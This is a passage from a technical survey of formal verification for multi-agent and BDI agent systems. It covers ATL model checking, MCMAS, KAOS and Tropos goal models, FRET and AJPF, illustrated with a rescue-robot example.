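Only the last reading is much use to somebody who has to act. It holds for the pair because they can split up. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) calls a similar condition *strong uniformity*, which requires the strategy to work from every starting state that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the real one.

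What robot 1 can guarantee also depends on its memory. Given more time, it could find the person on its own by checking square 6, coming back and checking square 8. But if it sees only its own position and remembers nothing, square 5 looks the same before and after the first check, so it keeps returning to square 6. With full information, an agent never needs memory to achieve an ATL goal.

Model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have perfect recall but imperfect information. Researchers had long cited unpublished work by Yannakakis for this result before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They turn any Turing machine into a game with three agents. Successive levels of the game tree represent the machine's tape, one cell per path. Agents 1 and 2 must each make the same move on paths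 they cannot tell apart, which forces them to copy information correctly from one cell to the next. The two agents can keep the game out of an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts.

One way to avoid undecidability is to restrict agents to memoryless strategies. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* places the complexity of the resulting variants between Δ₂ᴾ-complete and PSPACE-complete. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is decidable even with memory if the agents' observations form a hierarchy, so that each agent sees at least as much as the next.

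### The MCMAS model checker

Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, describe an open-source model checker for ATL and for statements about what agents know. Its input language, ISPL, describes each agent by its private variables, its actions, a protocol that lists the actions allowed in each local state, and rules for how the variables change. A special agent represents the environment. Part of the slab example would look like this:

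```
Agent Environment
  ...
  Evolution:
    open=true if
      ((Robot1.Action=pull6) and (Robot2.Action=pull8)) or
      ((Robot1.Action=pull8) and (Robot2.Action=pull6));
  end Evolution
end Agent

Evaluation
  found if (Environment.open=true);
end Evaluation

Groups
  pair = {Robot1, Robot2};
end Groups

Formulae
  <pair> F found;
end Formulae
```

MCMAS first computes the reachable states. It then evaluates the formula from the inside out by backward marking, and checks whether the resulting set includes every initial state. To save memory, it stores sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams, which merge the repeated parts of a truth table.

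By default, MCMAS lets an agent act differently in two states that look the same to it, so robot 1 would pass the test of whether it can find a person on square 6 or 8 in one move. An option restricts the check to uniform strategies, which choose the same action in states that look the same to the agent, and the robot then fails. Agents have no built-in memory of the past, but a designer can add variables that record a limited part of it.

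Lomuscio and colleagues report that they analysed models of services and business processes with up to 10¹² states "with no difficulty". But checking time can rise quickly, as it did for one of their test puzzles, in which a warden takes prisoners one at a time to a room with a light switch until one of them correctly announces that all have been there. Checking a known solution took about 11 seconds for 10 prisoners and more than an hour and a half for 25.

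Another test uses the story of Tian Ji, a general who races his horses against a king's. The king's horse is faster in every class, but the general knows that the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest. Given the formula `⟨⟨TianJi⟩⟩ F win`, MCMAS finds the winning strategy, which is to lose the first race with the slowest horse, then win the other two with the fastest and the middle one. With 40 horses on each side, MCMAS took under four minutes with the best ordering of variables in the decision diagrams, but had not finished after 24 hours with another ordering.

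### Generating BDI plans from ATL

MCMAS can return a strategy along with its verdict, so it can also help to write plan libraries. Léveillé's tool ATLantis, presented in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), turns these strategies into AgentSpeak plans. The user supplies an ISPL model with the goals as ATL formulas. For each goal and each possible state of the agent's knowledge, ATLantis calls MCMAS and writes the strategy as a plan, with that state of knowledge as its context.

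Léveillé tested it on one game, Goldseeker. Two agents start at random places on a grid of four rows and three columns, with some obstacles, and must mine a treasure together. Each may mine only once. For itself and for its partner, an agent may consider any non-empty set of rows and any non-empty set of columns possible, which gives 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 plans for one agent. Generating the plans took just under five minutes. While playing, an agent updates its beliefs after every observation, drops its current plan and takes the first step of the plan that matches its new beliefs.

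In the published run, the agents work out their positions from the obstacles they see and approach the treasure. One agent wastes a turn trying to move where it cannot go, because MCMAS returns a winning strategy, not necessarily the shortest one.

A more serious weakness is that a plan may rest on a guess. Léveillé skipped the search for uniform strategies in Goldseeker, judging them unlikely to exist, and uses "uniform" in a nonstandard sense, for a goal that only one strategy can achieve. If MCMAS finds no strategy for what the agent knows, the tool also fills in values for the unknown variables and reuses a plan made for those values. An agent that replans after every observation can recover from many bad guesses, but not from one that uses up its only chance to mine.

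The tool also assumes that every other agent knows everything. Léveillé attributes this assumption to the model checker MCMAS, but Lomuscio and colleagues describe models in which each agent has its own limited view. The restriction therefore seems to come from how ATLantis uses MCMAS. The method needs a correct, deterministic model, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of variables. Léveillé has not tested the method on larger systems.

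### What agents can do and what they want

ATL and Strategy Logic express what agents can do, whereas BDI logics express what they want. `⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ F found` can be true even if neither robot wants to find anybody. Rao and Georgeff's `optional F found` is true in the slab example, but it does not express that the robots need each other. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) concludes that BDI logics based on CTL are generally too weak to represent ability.

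The logic BDI-ATLES combines the BDI model of agents with reasoning about coalitions. Its coalition operator has two extra labels that give some of the agents a plan library and a set of starting goals. Such an agent may only take actions from plans that serve one of its current goals and whose context is true. If no plan qualifies, it does nothing. The operator describes what a coalition can guarantee when these agents behave as BDI agents and any others may take any physically possible action.

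This can change what robot 1 is able to do alone:

| Robot 2's goal | Robot 2's plans | Can robot 1 guarantee `F found`? |
|---|---|---|
| `found` | pull from 8 | yes, by pulling from 6 |
| `found` | pull from 6, pull from 8 | no |
| none | pull from 8 | no, robot 2 does nothing |

Yadav and Sardina state that a coalition never loses ability when agents outside it have fewer goals or plans. The second row fits this, since robot 1 does better when its partner has one plan than when it has two. The third row looks like a counterexample, because robot 1 relied on robot 2 having a goal.

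A designer can also compare what a team could physically do with what its plans let it do. If both robots have only the plan of pulling from 8, they cannot open the slab, although two robots with better plans could.

Yadav and Sardina's model-checking algorithm takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals, but only polynomial time if all the goals are reactive maintenance goals. An earlier logic, ATL with intentions, keeps the polynomial time of ATL by storing the intentions in the model, but it is not linked to a programming language. BDI-ATLES is, but only for simple programs in which each plan is a single action without subgoals and every agent sees the whole state. It therefore cannot yet describe AgentSpeak's stacks of plans or a robot that does not know where the person is.

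## Goal models, patterns and structured English that compile to formulas

Temporal and strategic formulas have exact meanings, but engineers find them hard to write correctly. Several notations let an engineer state a goal as a diagram, a template or a restricted English sentence, and software then translates it into a formula. Most of these notations come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for. In this field, a goal usually belongs to a whole system, including the people in it, and no program has to store it.

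### Refining goals in KAOS

KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", arranges goals in a graph. The name of each goal begins with a keyword that determines the pattern of its formula. The patterns given by van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, use C for a current condition, T for a target and N for a new condition that ends the obligation:

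| Keyword | Formula | For the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | `G (C → F T)` | `G (ordered → F found)` |
| Cease | `G (C → F ¬T)` | `G (found → F ¬searching)` |
| Maintain | `G (C → T)` or `G (C → (T W N))` | `G (ordered → (ordered W found))` |
| Avoid | `G (C → ¬T)` or `G (C → (¬T W N))` | `G ¬flat` |

The operators can also include deadlines. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's main example, an ambulance service must respond to each call within three minutes by mobilizing an ambulance that can reach the scene in eleven minutes.

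The engineer refines each goal by asking how the system could achieve it, and stops when every subgoal is assigned to a single agent. In KAOS, an agent may be a person, a device or a program. A subgoal assigned to the new software is called a requirement, while one assigned to any other agent is called an expectation, which the software cannot enforce.

Take again the case where a human crew has to clear the rubble around square 9 before the robot can reach the person. The goal is `G (ordered → F found)`: if the operator has ordered a search, the robot eventually finds the person. A first refinement might have two subgoals:

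```
Crew      G (ordered → F clear)
Robot     G (ordered ∧ clear → F found)
```

These look sufficient, but the operator might withdraw the order before the crew has cleared the way. The robot's subgoal applies only while the order stands, so the robot may then stay where it is. Both subgoals are true, and nobody finds the person. The refinement needs a third subgoal:

```
Operator  G (ordered → (ordered W found))
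```

Now the order stands until the robot finds the person, or forever if it never does. If the order stood forever, the crew would eventually clear the way, and the robot would then have to find the person. So the robot finds the person in either case.

Van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, requires in general that the subgoals and the known facts about the domain together logically entail the parent goal. The subgoals must also be consistent with those facts and with each other, and none may be superfluous.

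An engineer can check this with a theorem prover, which takes expert help, or match the refinement against a catalogue of patterns already proved correct. A third option is FAUST, a tool that searches for a trace that satisfies the subgoals but violates the parent. In van Lamsweerde's example, a train should move to the next block of track once the signal is "go". FAUST returns a trace in which the train rolls back to the previous block, so the missing subgoal is that the train must wait where it is. FAUST only searches traces up to a chosen length, so it can reveal a missing subgoal but cannot prove that none is missing.

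A logically complete refinement may still give an agent a job it cannot do. If the robot cannot see whether the way is clear, it must rely on radio messages from the crew, and the engineer must add a subgoal that these messages be accurate. Van Lamsweerde also lists a target with no deadline as one cause of unrealizable goals, so the robot's subgoal should require it to find the person within a set limit, such as ten moves.

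### Looking for obstacles

First drafts of goals tend to be too optimistic. KAOS therefore has engineers look for *obstacles*, conditions that could really occur and that would make a goal false. To find one, the engineer negates the goal and works backwards. The negation of the crew's subgoal is

`F (ordered ∧ G ¬clear)`

Suppose the crew cannot clear the way while the rubble is too heavy to lift, so `G (heavy → ¬clear)` is a known fact. Then `F (ordered ∧ G heavy)` is an obstacle, since it implies the negated subgoal and could happen. The engineer might respond by adding the goal of bringing a crane, giving the job to another agent, or weakening the original goal to cover only people the robot can reach.

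How complete such a list is depends on what the engineer knows. Van Lamsweerde and Letier retell an example based on a real aircraft incident. A plane moving on the runway should have reverse thrust available, and its software enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning. This relies on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The assumption fails if the wheels are not out, the wheels are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning. These three obstacles are a complete list only if nothing else can stop the wheels from turning, and the engineer has to supply that fact about planes.

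KAOS is still in use. *QUARE* (2026), a system in which several software agents negotiate requirements, merges the results into one KAOS hierarchy. The hierarchy cannot contain cycles, because a goal in a cycle would depend on itself. *ArgRE* (2026) also uses KAOS, rather than the rival notation i*, because i* lacks the necessary refinement hierarchy.

### Tropos and Formal Tropos

The strength of i* is that it shows who depends on whom. An i* diagram contains actors, their goals and tasks, and the dependencies between them, such as a robot relying on a crew to clear its way. Tropos is a method for designing agent systems that starts from such diagrams. A diagram does not specify when a dependency arises or what would satisfy it, so Fuxman, Liu and colleagues, in *Specifying and Analyzing Early Requirements in Tropos*, present Formal Tropos, which adds temporal formulas inspired by KAOS.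 Part of the rescue could look like this:

```
Goal FindPerson
  Actor Robot
  Mode achieve
  Attribute constant person : Person
  Fulfillment definition  person.found

Goal Dependency ClearWay
  Depender Robot
  Dependee Crew
  Mode achieve
  Attribute constant find : FindPerson
  Creation condition      ¬Fulfilled(find)
```

The last line means that the robot can start to depend on the crew only if it has not yet found the person. Much of the temporal logic is implicit in the keywords. An `achieve` goal must meet its fulfilment condition when it succeeds, whereas a `maintain` goal must meet it throughout.

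The T-Tool translates these descriptions into input for the model checker NuSMV. It turns each goal into a class with a true-or-false variable, `fulfilled`, and each condition into a temporal constraint. The engineer can then check whether any scenario satisfies all the constraints, whether a desired outcome is possible in at least one scenario, and whether an assertion holds in every scenario.

Since NuSMV needs a finite model, the engineer must limit how many instances of each class can exist, and a low limit can hide mistakes. Fuxman and colleagues modelled a university exam. In one scenario, a teacher gives the exam because one student wants to pass it, then waits for an answer from a second student who never intended to take it. This fault cannot occur in a model with only one student. Their assertion that every mark has a corresponding answer held with one instance of each class, but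 failed when the model allowed up to two. A search limited to short traces found the counterexample in under a minute, while an exhaustive check of the same model ran out of time.

*Engineering and verifying agent-oriented requirements augmented by business constraints with B-Tropos* (2010) extends Tropos with declarative business rules and automatically translates the models into computational logic.

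### Specification patterns

A specification pattern pairs a common kind of requirement with a template formula, so that engineers do not have to write a new formula each time. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues introduced patterns for program properties, and other researchers added deadlines and probabilities. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues extended the idea to mobile robots, deriving 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements they collected from robotics papers.

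One of these patterns, Ordered Visit, is for a robot that must visit places in a given order. Suppose the search robot should visit the charger and then square 9. An engineer might write

`F (at1 ∧ F at9)`

A robot that goes to 9, then to 1 and back to 9 satisfies this formula, although it reached 9 before it had recharged. Ordered Visit excludes such traces with a second condition:

`F (at1 ∧ F at9) ∧ (¬at9 U at1)`

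The catalogue keeps the weaker formula as a separate pattern, Sequenced Visit, so the engineer has to decide which one the mission needs.

PsALM, the tool by Menghi and colleagues, lets engineers combine patterns in structured English and generates LTL or CTL formulas for planners and model checkers. Menghi and colleagues could obtain 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications from the patterns in their catalogue. They also wrote five missions with Bosch and PAL Robotics, and real robots carried out the resulting plans correctly.

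But a template can still differ from its English description. The pattern for entering a place at least three times, applied to the charger, gives

`F (at1 ∧ X F (at1 ∧ X F at1))`

The formula counts states in which the robot is at the charger, so a robot that drives there once and stays for three states satisfies it. An engineer who wants three separate visits has to add a condition that the robot leaves between them.

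### FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) prescribes the form of the whole sentence. A requirement has six fields, of which only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. Here is one for the search robot, where `low` means that the charge is below five:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | (blank) | the requirement applies at all times |
| Condition | when `low` | what triggers it |
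| Component | the Robot | who must meet it |
| Shall | shall | |
| Timing | within 4 ticks | the deadline, in time steps |
| Response | satisfy `at1` | what must become true |

On infinite traces, FRET's formula for this sentence amounts to:

```
(low → F[0,4] at1)  ∧  G ((¬low ∧ X low) → X F[0,4] at1)
```

The first half applies if the charge is low at the start, and the second applies each time it becomes low. A robot that starts on square 4 with three units must therefore visit the charger within four steps, so it cannot drive straight to square 9 and stay there.

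FRET takes "when" to mean the moment the condition becomes true. Suppose the charger is broken and the robot arrives on time with its charge still low. It has met the requirement and may leave again without ever having to return. The formula `G (low → F[0,4] at1)` would keep requiring it to come back for as long as its charge was low. Many readers would expect the English sentence to have this second meaning, so engineers need to check the formula that FRET generates.

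FRET also produces formulas that refer only to the past, which a monitor can evaluate while the system runs. Engineers can export requirements to CoCoSim, which checks models built in the engineering software Simulink, or to Copilot, which generates monitoring programs. FRET can use the model checker Kind 2 to test whether any component could meet all the requirements in a set.

### Compiling whole goal models

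Some tools translate the whole hierarchy of goals. Aziz's *From Goal-Oriented Requirements to Event-B Specifications* connects KAOS-style goals with Event-B, a method in which engineers start from an abstract model and prove that each more detailed version is correct. The goals help engineers identify the properties that matter, and Event-B adds the design.

*SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* (2018) describes rules that turn each goal into an event, with a guard for when it may occur and a postcondition for its result. Every refinement then requires proofs. Suppose the robot's goal of finding the person has two milestones, recharging and then searching. The engineer must prove, among other things, that the robot may start recharging only when it may start the parent goal, and that the search's result implies the parent goal's result. If two subgoals are alternatives, completing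 one must disable the other.

Other methods calculate how likely a goal is to succeed. *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (2020) estimates the probability of each basic obstacle and carries these figures up the goal model. For the rescue, suppose the crew fails to clear the way in 10% of cases, the robot misses the person in 5%, and the operator withdraws the order in 2%. If these events are independent, the goal succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 84%. But a second collapse could both stop the crew and damage the robot, in which case multiplying the probabilities would give the wrong answer.

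The GODA framework translates goal models into input for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. For planning, MutRoSe combines a goal model with a hierarchical description of tasks to divide a mission among several robots.

Engineers have also applied goal models to molecular systems, such as the watchdog timer in *Runtime Fault Detection in Programmed Molecular Systems* (2017). The timer should raise an alarm exactly when no "heartbeat" signal has arrived within a set time. The researchers refined this goal into formal properties for simulation and model checking. They found the goal diagram intuitive enough to use in discussions with molecular biologists.

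### Goal models inside the agent

PRACTIONIST, a framework for programming BDI agents, lets the running agent consult its own goal model. Morreale, Bonura and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, define a goal by two conditions, one for success and one for whether success is possible. The programmer can then declare relations between goals:

- **Inconsistency**: if one goal succeeds, the other fails. The programmer may also state which one the agent prefers.
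- **Entailment**: if one goal succeeds, so does the other.
- **Precondition**: one goal must succeed before the agent can pursue the other.
- **Dependence**: a precondition that must also stay satisfied while the agent pursues the other goal.

Before committing to a new goal, the agent checks that the goal is possible and compatible with its active goals. If the new goal conflicts with an active one, the agent switches to the new goal only if it prefers it. The agent does not plan for a goal that an active goal already entails. For example, a robot pursuing `found ∧ at1` needs no separate plan for `found`. If `found` depends on having enough charge and the battery runs low, the robot recharges before resuming the search.

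The PRACTIONIST framework also infers some relations between goals, such as that achieving p is inconsistent with achieving ¬p. An agent with both goals would therefore give up one, even though it could have achieved one after the other.

### The BDI Ontology

The BDI Ontology, presented by Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, provides a shared vocabulary for recording an agent's attitudes as structured data. It is written in OWL 2, a standard language for defining categories and the relations between them. The search robot's record could include these lines:

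```
:b1  a bdi:Belief ;     bdi:motivates :d1 .
:d1  a bdi:Desire .
:i1  a bdi:Intention ;  bdi:fulfils :d1 ;  bdi:specifies :p1 .
:p1  a bdi:Plan ;       bdi:addresses :g1 .
```

Here `b1` is the belief that a person is on square 9, `d1` the desire to find them, `i1` the resulting intention, `p1` the plan and `g1` the goal. To find out why the robot has this intention, a user can run a query:

```
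SELECT ?belief WHERE {
  :i1 bdi:fulfils ?desire .
  ?belief bdi:motivates ?desire . }
```

The answer is `b1`. Zuppiroli and colleagues designed the ontology around 18 such questions, including which attitudes an agent had at a given time, what triggered a mental process, and what order a plan's tasks follow. Automatic reasoning can also catch some errors, such as an entry recorded as both a belief and a desire.

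However, the ontology has no rule for when two intentions conflict, so the record stays consistent even if the robot intends both to drive straight to square 9 and to return to the charger at once. Zuppiroli and colleagues left this rule out on purpose, so that an agent can have incompatible intentions before it commits itself. The queries also cannot establish whether a plan will work. A query for the tasks in the direct route from square 4 returns squares 5, 6 and 9 in the right order, even if the robot has only three units of charge. Predicting that the battery will run flat requires a model of what each move does.

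Zuppiroli and colleagues also tested whether the ontology helps a language model, GPT-4o, find contradictions. In two of nine tests, adding the ontology to the prompt led the model to report inconsistencies it had otherwise missed. One of these, that a person cannot buy water filters while at work, is doubtful because people can order them online. The researchers describe the trial as a proof of feasibility, because the sample was small and they could not fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's design.

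## Model checking agent programs

The BDI Ontology can record what an agent has believed and intended so far. A developer needs a model checker to find out what the agent might do in every situation its program allows. Most checkers, including MCMAS, examine a hand-written model of the system, which may differ from the actual software. A *program model checker* avoids this mismatch by executing the program itself in every way it could run.

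### Running the agent inside a model checker

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) model checks BDI programs. It extends Java PathFinder, a virtual machine for running Java code. When a program could continue in several ways, for instance because it draws a random number, Java PathFinder saves the program's state, follows one path, then goes back and tries the others, whereas an ordinary virtual machine follows only one.

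Few BDI programs are written in Java, so AJPF relies on interpreters that are. Java PathFinder runs the interpreter, which runs the agent's program. Developers build these interpreters with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit that stores beliefs, goals and intentions in the same form for every language. AJPF can therefore look up an agent's beliefs whichever language the programmer used. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) lists interpreters for four languages, including GOAL and Gwendolen.

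Gwendolen resembles AgentSpeak, but it keeps an achievement goal until the agent has the matching belief. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, uses it to program a robot that searches a grid of nine squares. One of the plans, slightly simplified, is:

```
+!leave : { B at(S), ~B human(S), B unchecked(T) }
          <- +empty(S), -at(S), +at(T), move_to(T);
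```

The robot has the goal of being able to leave the area. If it is on square S and does not believe there is a person there (`~B` means "does not believe"), it marks S as empty and drives to an unchecked square T.

AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run in operation (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, 2022). It does this beforehand, so the check does not slow the agent down. But the action `move_to` is only a name in this code. Gwendolen programmers generally implement actions in a separate Java environment (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, 2020). A plan can also suspend itself until the agent has a certain belief, such as that it has arrived.

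Model checking therefore requires a substitute for the robot's environment. Dennis and colleagues replace the sensors with a random source. Each time the robot looks, Java PathFinder tries both possible observations, a person or no person. The check covers every sequence of observations, including some that would not occur in a real building.

### The property language

AJPF's formulas can refer to five kinds of fact about the program's current state. Here `f` is a simple fact such as `found`:

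| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| `B f` | f follows from the agent's beliefs, by the rules of its programming language |
| `G f` | f is in the agent's set of goals |
| `I f` | f is in the agent's set of goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| `A f` | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent performed it |
| `P f` | f is true in the environment in which the program runs |

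The first four also name the agent, which matters when there are several. `G` stands for a goal here, so `□` means "always" and `◇` means "eventually". AJPF derives both from "until" and "release". "Release" means that one condition holds up to and including the moment when another becomes true, or forever if the other never does. A temporal formula must be true of every run of the program.

These operators are much simpler than those of the BDI logics. To evaluate `B found`, AJPF queries the agent's beliefs and does not need sets of possible worlds. Whether an agent has an intention also depends only on its present state, whereas in Cohen and Levesque's logic a later fault could mean that the agent had never had a persistent goal. However, `f` cannot contain another operator, so "The robot believes it can still reach the person" has no direct translation, and the programmer has to supply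 a belief such as `sealed_off`.

A goal becomes an intention only when the agent has selected a plan for it, and this affects how a developer should write a commitment strategy. With `W` for weak "until", blind commitment to finding the person is:

`□ (G found → (G found W B found))`

If the formula used `I` instead of `G`, it could fail for a perfectly persistent robot, because a robot that has finished one plan and not yet selected the next has a goal but no intention.

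### The rescue property

In the rescue study, the search robot reports any person it finds to a second robot, which lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the lifting robot believes there is a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them:

`□ (B human → ◇ (B free ∨ I free))`

Suppose the message says that the person is on square 9. The lifting robot's program then goes through these stages:

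| What happens | `B human` | `G free` | `I free` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | no | no | no |
| The robot adopts its content as a belief | yes | no | no |
| A plan responds by posting the goal | yes | yes | no |
| The robot selects the plan of driving to square 9 | yes | yes | yes |

The formula's requirement applies to the robot from the second row on and is met in the fourth. AJPF found no run that violated the property, that is, no run in which the robot believed there was a trapped person but never afterwards intended to free them or believed they were free.

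The `□` at the front is easy to forget, but without it the formula would apply only to the first state, in which the robot has not yet heard of anybody, so almost any program would satisfy it. Even with the `□`, the property is fairly weak, because a robot that forms the intention and drops it one step later also satisfies it.

A stronger property would be that the robot eventually believes the person is free. Dennis and colleagues could not prove this, because the robot keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the way is clear, and the random sensors may never do so. They could prove it from a further assumption:

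`□ (I free → ◇ B clear)`

This says that whenever the robot intends to free the person, it will eventually believe the rubble is gone.

They also checked the two robots separately. The search robot sends a message if it finds somebody, and a simpler version of the lifting robot frees the person if it receives the message. Together, these results imply that if every message arrives, then whenever the search robot finds somebody, the lifting robot eventually believes that person is free. Checking the robots separately saves a lot of work, because two programs with a thousand states each could have a million joint states, but checking them one at a time involves only two thousand.

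### Beliefs in place of outcomes

All these results concern what the robots believe and choose, a limit that Dennis and colleagues set deliberately. They propose checking that a robot always believes nothing bad is happening, `□ B ¬bad`, where a designer would normally want to prove that nothing bad ever happens, `□ ¬bad`. Similarly, they replace `◇ good` with `◇ B good`.

They argue that nobody can model the physical world completely, and that the assumptions in any such model tend to end up deep in its code, where users cannot see them. But an agent's choices are finite and can be inspected. Because the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, it also makes sense to ask whether it decides as a person would with the same information.

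Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the new safety formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, this means `□ ¬B bad`, which is weaker, since a robot with no beliefs about its battery never believes that the battery is flat. AJPF also cannot express `B ¬bad` directly, because `B` applies only to simple facts. The programmer can express the stronger reading by defining a positive fact, such as `safe`, and requiring the agent to believe it.

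A property about an agent's beliefs can hold even when those beliefs are false, as the search robot's program shows. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually have believed it was on each of the nine squares. But the plan above adds the belief `at(T)` before it calls `move_to(T)`, so a robot with jammed wheels would form the same beliefs without leaving its first square, and the property would still be true.

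Dennis and colleagues reply by writing down what has to be true of the world:

1. The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are on the same square.
2. The robot believes it is on a square exactly when it is there.
3. The person stays on one square of the grid.

The robot therefore actually finds the person. Suppose it never believed that it saw anybody. The verified property implies that it would at some point believe it was on the person's square. It would then be there by the second assumption, and would believe it saw the person by the first, which is a contradiction. So at some point it believes it sees the person, and it is right by the first assumption. An automatic prover confirmed the result for the nine-square grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person could crawl from square 9 to a square the robot has already searched.

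This reply doesn't make the robot's beliefs more reliable, but it shows engineers what they have to test. It can also expose a mismatch between the program and the assumptions. On a strict reading, the program breaks the second assumption on every move because it records the robot's arrival before the robot sets out.

A harder problem is that no real sensor is always right, and the theorem guarantees nothing once an assumption fails. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove probabilistic statements instead. For example, they would like to show that an agent whose sensors and actions are each 98% reliable has a 97% chance of never believing itself to be in a bad state.

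### Satellites and cars

Dennis and colleagues give no state counts or times for the rescue programs, which were written to illustrate the method. They give both for a group of satellites whose software they had already built and tested. Satellites in low orbit are in contact with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so they have to handle many problems themselves. Each satellite in the group must take up its position in a formation. It has three thrusters, each with two fuel lines, and switches to a thruster's second line if the first breaks.

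A separate program turns measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into facts such as "thruster x is broken". Dennis and colleagues could read off from this program which facts the agent might ever receive, and AJPF tried the combinations. These are some of the results, from a laptop:

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite reaches its position, no thruster breaks | 33 | 10 s |
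| The same, but thruster x may break and be repaired | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken; any of the three may break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader gets four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| A leader moves four satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Each result depends on stated assumptions, for instance that the satellite reaches its position if it carries out its movement plan. The second check covers only one thruster because the formula with assumptions about all three was too large for AJPF to process in a reasonable time.

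The checks found faults that testing had missed, even though the tests included a "gremlin" agent that deliberately caused failures. The program had no suitable plan when, for example, a thruster broke after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or when a repaired thruster broke again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

In the third study, an agent controls a car's speed and lane. Loos and colleagues had already proved, with a theorem prover for physical motion, that cars do not collide if they accelerate only when a certain formula gives a safe distance. The new agent also had goals of its own, such as driving at the speed limit, and followed the British rule of keeping left except to overtake. AJPF verified that these additions did not make it break the safety rule:

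`□ (A accelerate → B safe)`

It also verified that the car changes lane only when it believes this is safe. The two proofs complement each other because the first covers the motion of the cars and the second covers the agent's decisions. The combined argument still assumes that the car calculates `safe` correctly.

### Translating agent programs for other checkers

AJPF is slow because it executes a whole interpreter to produce each new state. Several groups instead translate the agent program into the input language of a faster, general-purpose model checker, but the translated program may not behave like the original.

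**AgentSpeak to SPIN.** The first such translation, from 2003, turned a restricted version of AgentSpeak into input for the model checker SPIN. Yang and Holvoet report that SPIN took 65 seconds to check one property and AJPF took nine hours. But they point out that SPIN examines an abstract version of the agent and that the translation is hard to understand. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) add in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* that such translations leave out features like recovery from failed plans, and that this one came without a proof of correctness. A developer of the robot beside the rubble would want to check how it recovers from a failed plan.

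Yang and Holvoet's language, vGOAL, extends GOAL. Their translator runs vGOAL's decision procedure from each state to find the possible next states, and they prove that the resulting model is equivalent to the original program. A state contains each agent's beliefs and current goal, but not messages or later goals. The translator writes the model either for NuSMV or, with probabilities for the outcomes of actions, for the probabilistic checker Storm.

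The probabilistic version treats an agent's free choices as random. If an agent may take either of two actions and both always succeed, the algorithm gives each a probability of one half. The result then describes an agent that chooses at random, which may not be how the real agent decides.

Yang and Holvoet tested the method on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. When each robot made one delivery along the same route, the model had 1,799 states. The translator took 90 seconds to build it, and NuSMV took less than two seconds to check it. With three deliveries each, the model had 45,743 states, and building it took almost seven hours and checking it took 24 minutes.

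For such cases they offer a shortcut that checks each robot on its own and then all three together with every combination of single deliveries. This took about 25 minutes in total. Any error it finds is real, but finding none does not prove that the full program is correct.

Their formulas also show that a faithful model is not enough. They want to verify that the robots can finish without any error on the way, and they treat these two formulas as equivalent:

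```
NuSMV   EG (no_error → EF finished)
Storm   P>0 [ no_error U (no_error ∧ finished) ]
```

The second formula has the intended meaning, that such a run has a probability above zero. In the first, `EG` means "always, on some path" and `EF` means "eventually, on some path". The first formula is also true if every route to the finish goes through an error from which the robots recover, because the implication is true whenever there is an error. The two formulas gave the same results in these tests but could differ in others.

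**CAN to bigraphs and PRISM.** Archibald and colleagues translate CAN, the language of the `Goal(s, P, f)` construct, into *bigraphs*, which are diagrams of nested and linked boxes, with rules for replacing one part of a diagram with another. One box might hold the agent's beliefs and another its intentions, and a rule might remove a finished plan. The translation includes declarative goals, parallel plans and recovery from failure, but excludes plans that call themselves, which could produce infinitely many states. Archibald and colleagues prove that every step in CAN corresponds to a finite sequence of rule applications. The tool BigraphER generates all reachable diagrams and can export them to a model checker such as PRISM.

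They also criticize the approach behind AJPF. Checking an interpreter shows how the agent will behave, but the interpreter may depart from the official definition of the language. Conversely, a program that is correct by CAN's definition could still fail in a faulty interpreter. Checking the software that will run matters more for a robot about to enter a building, while a model of the language is more useful for comparing designs before anybody has built an interpreter.

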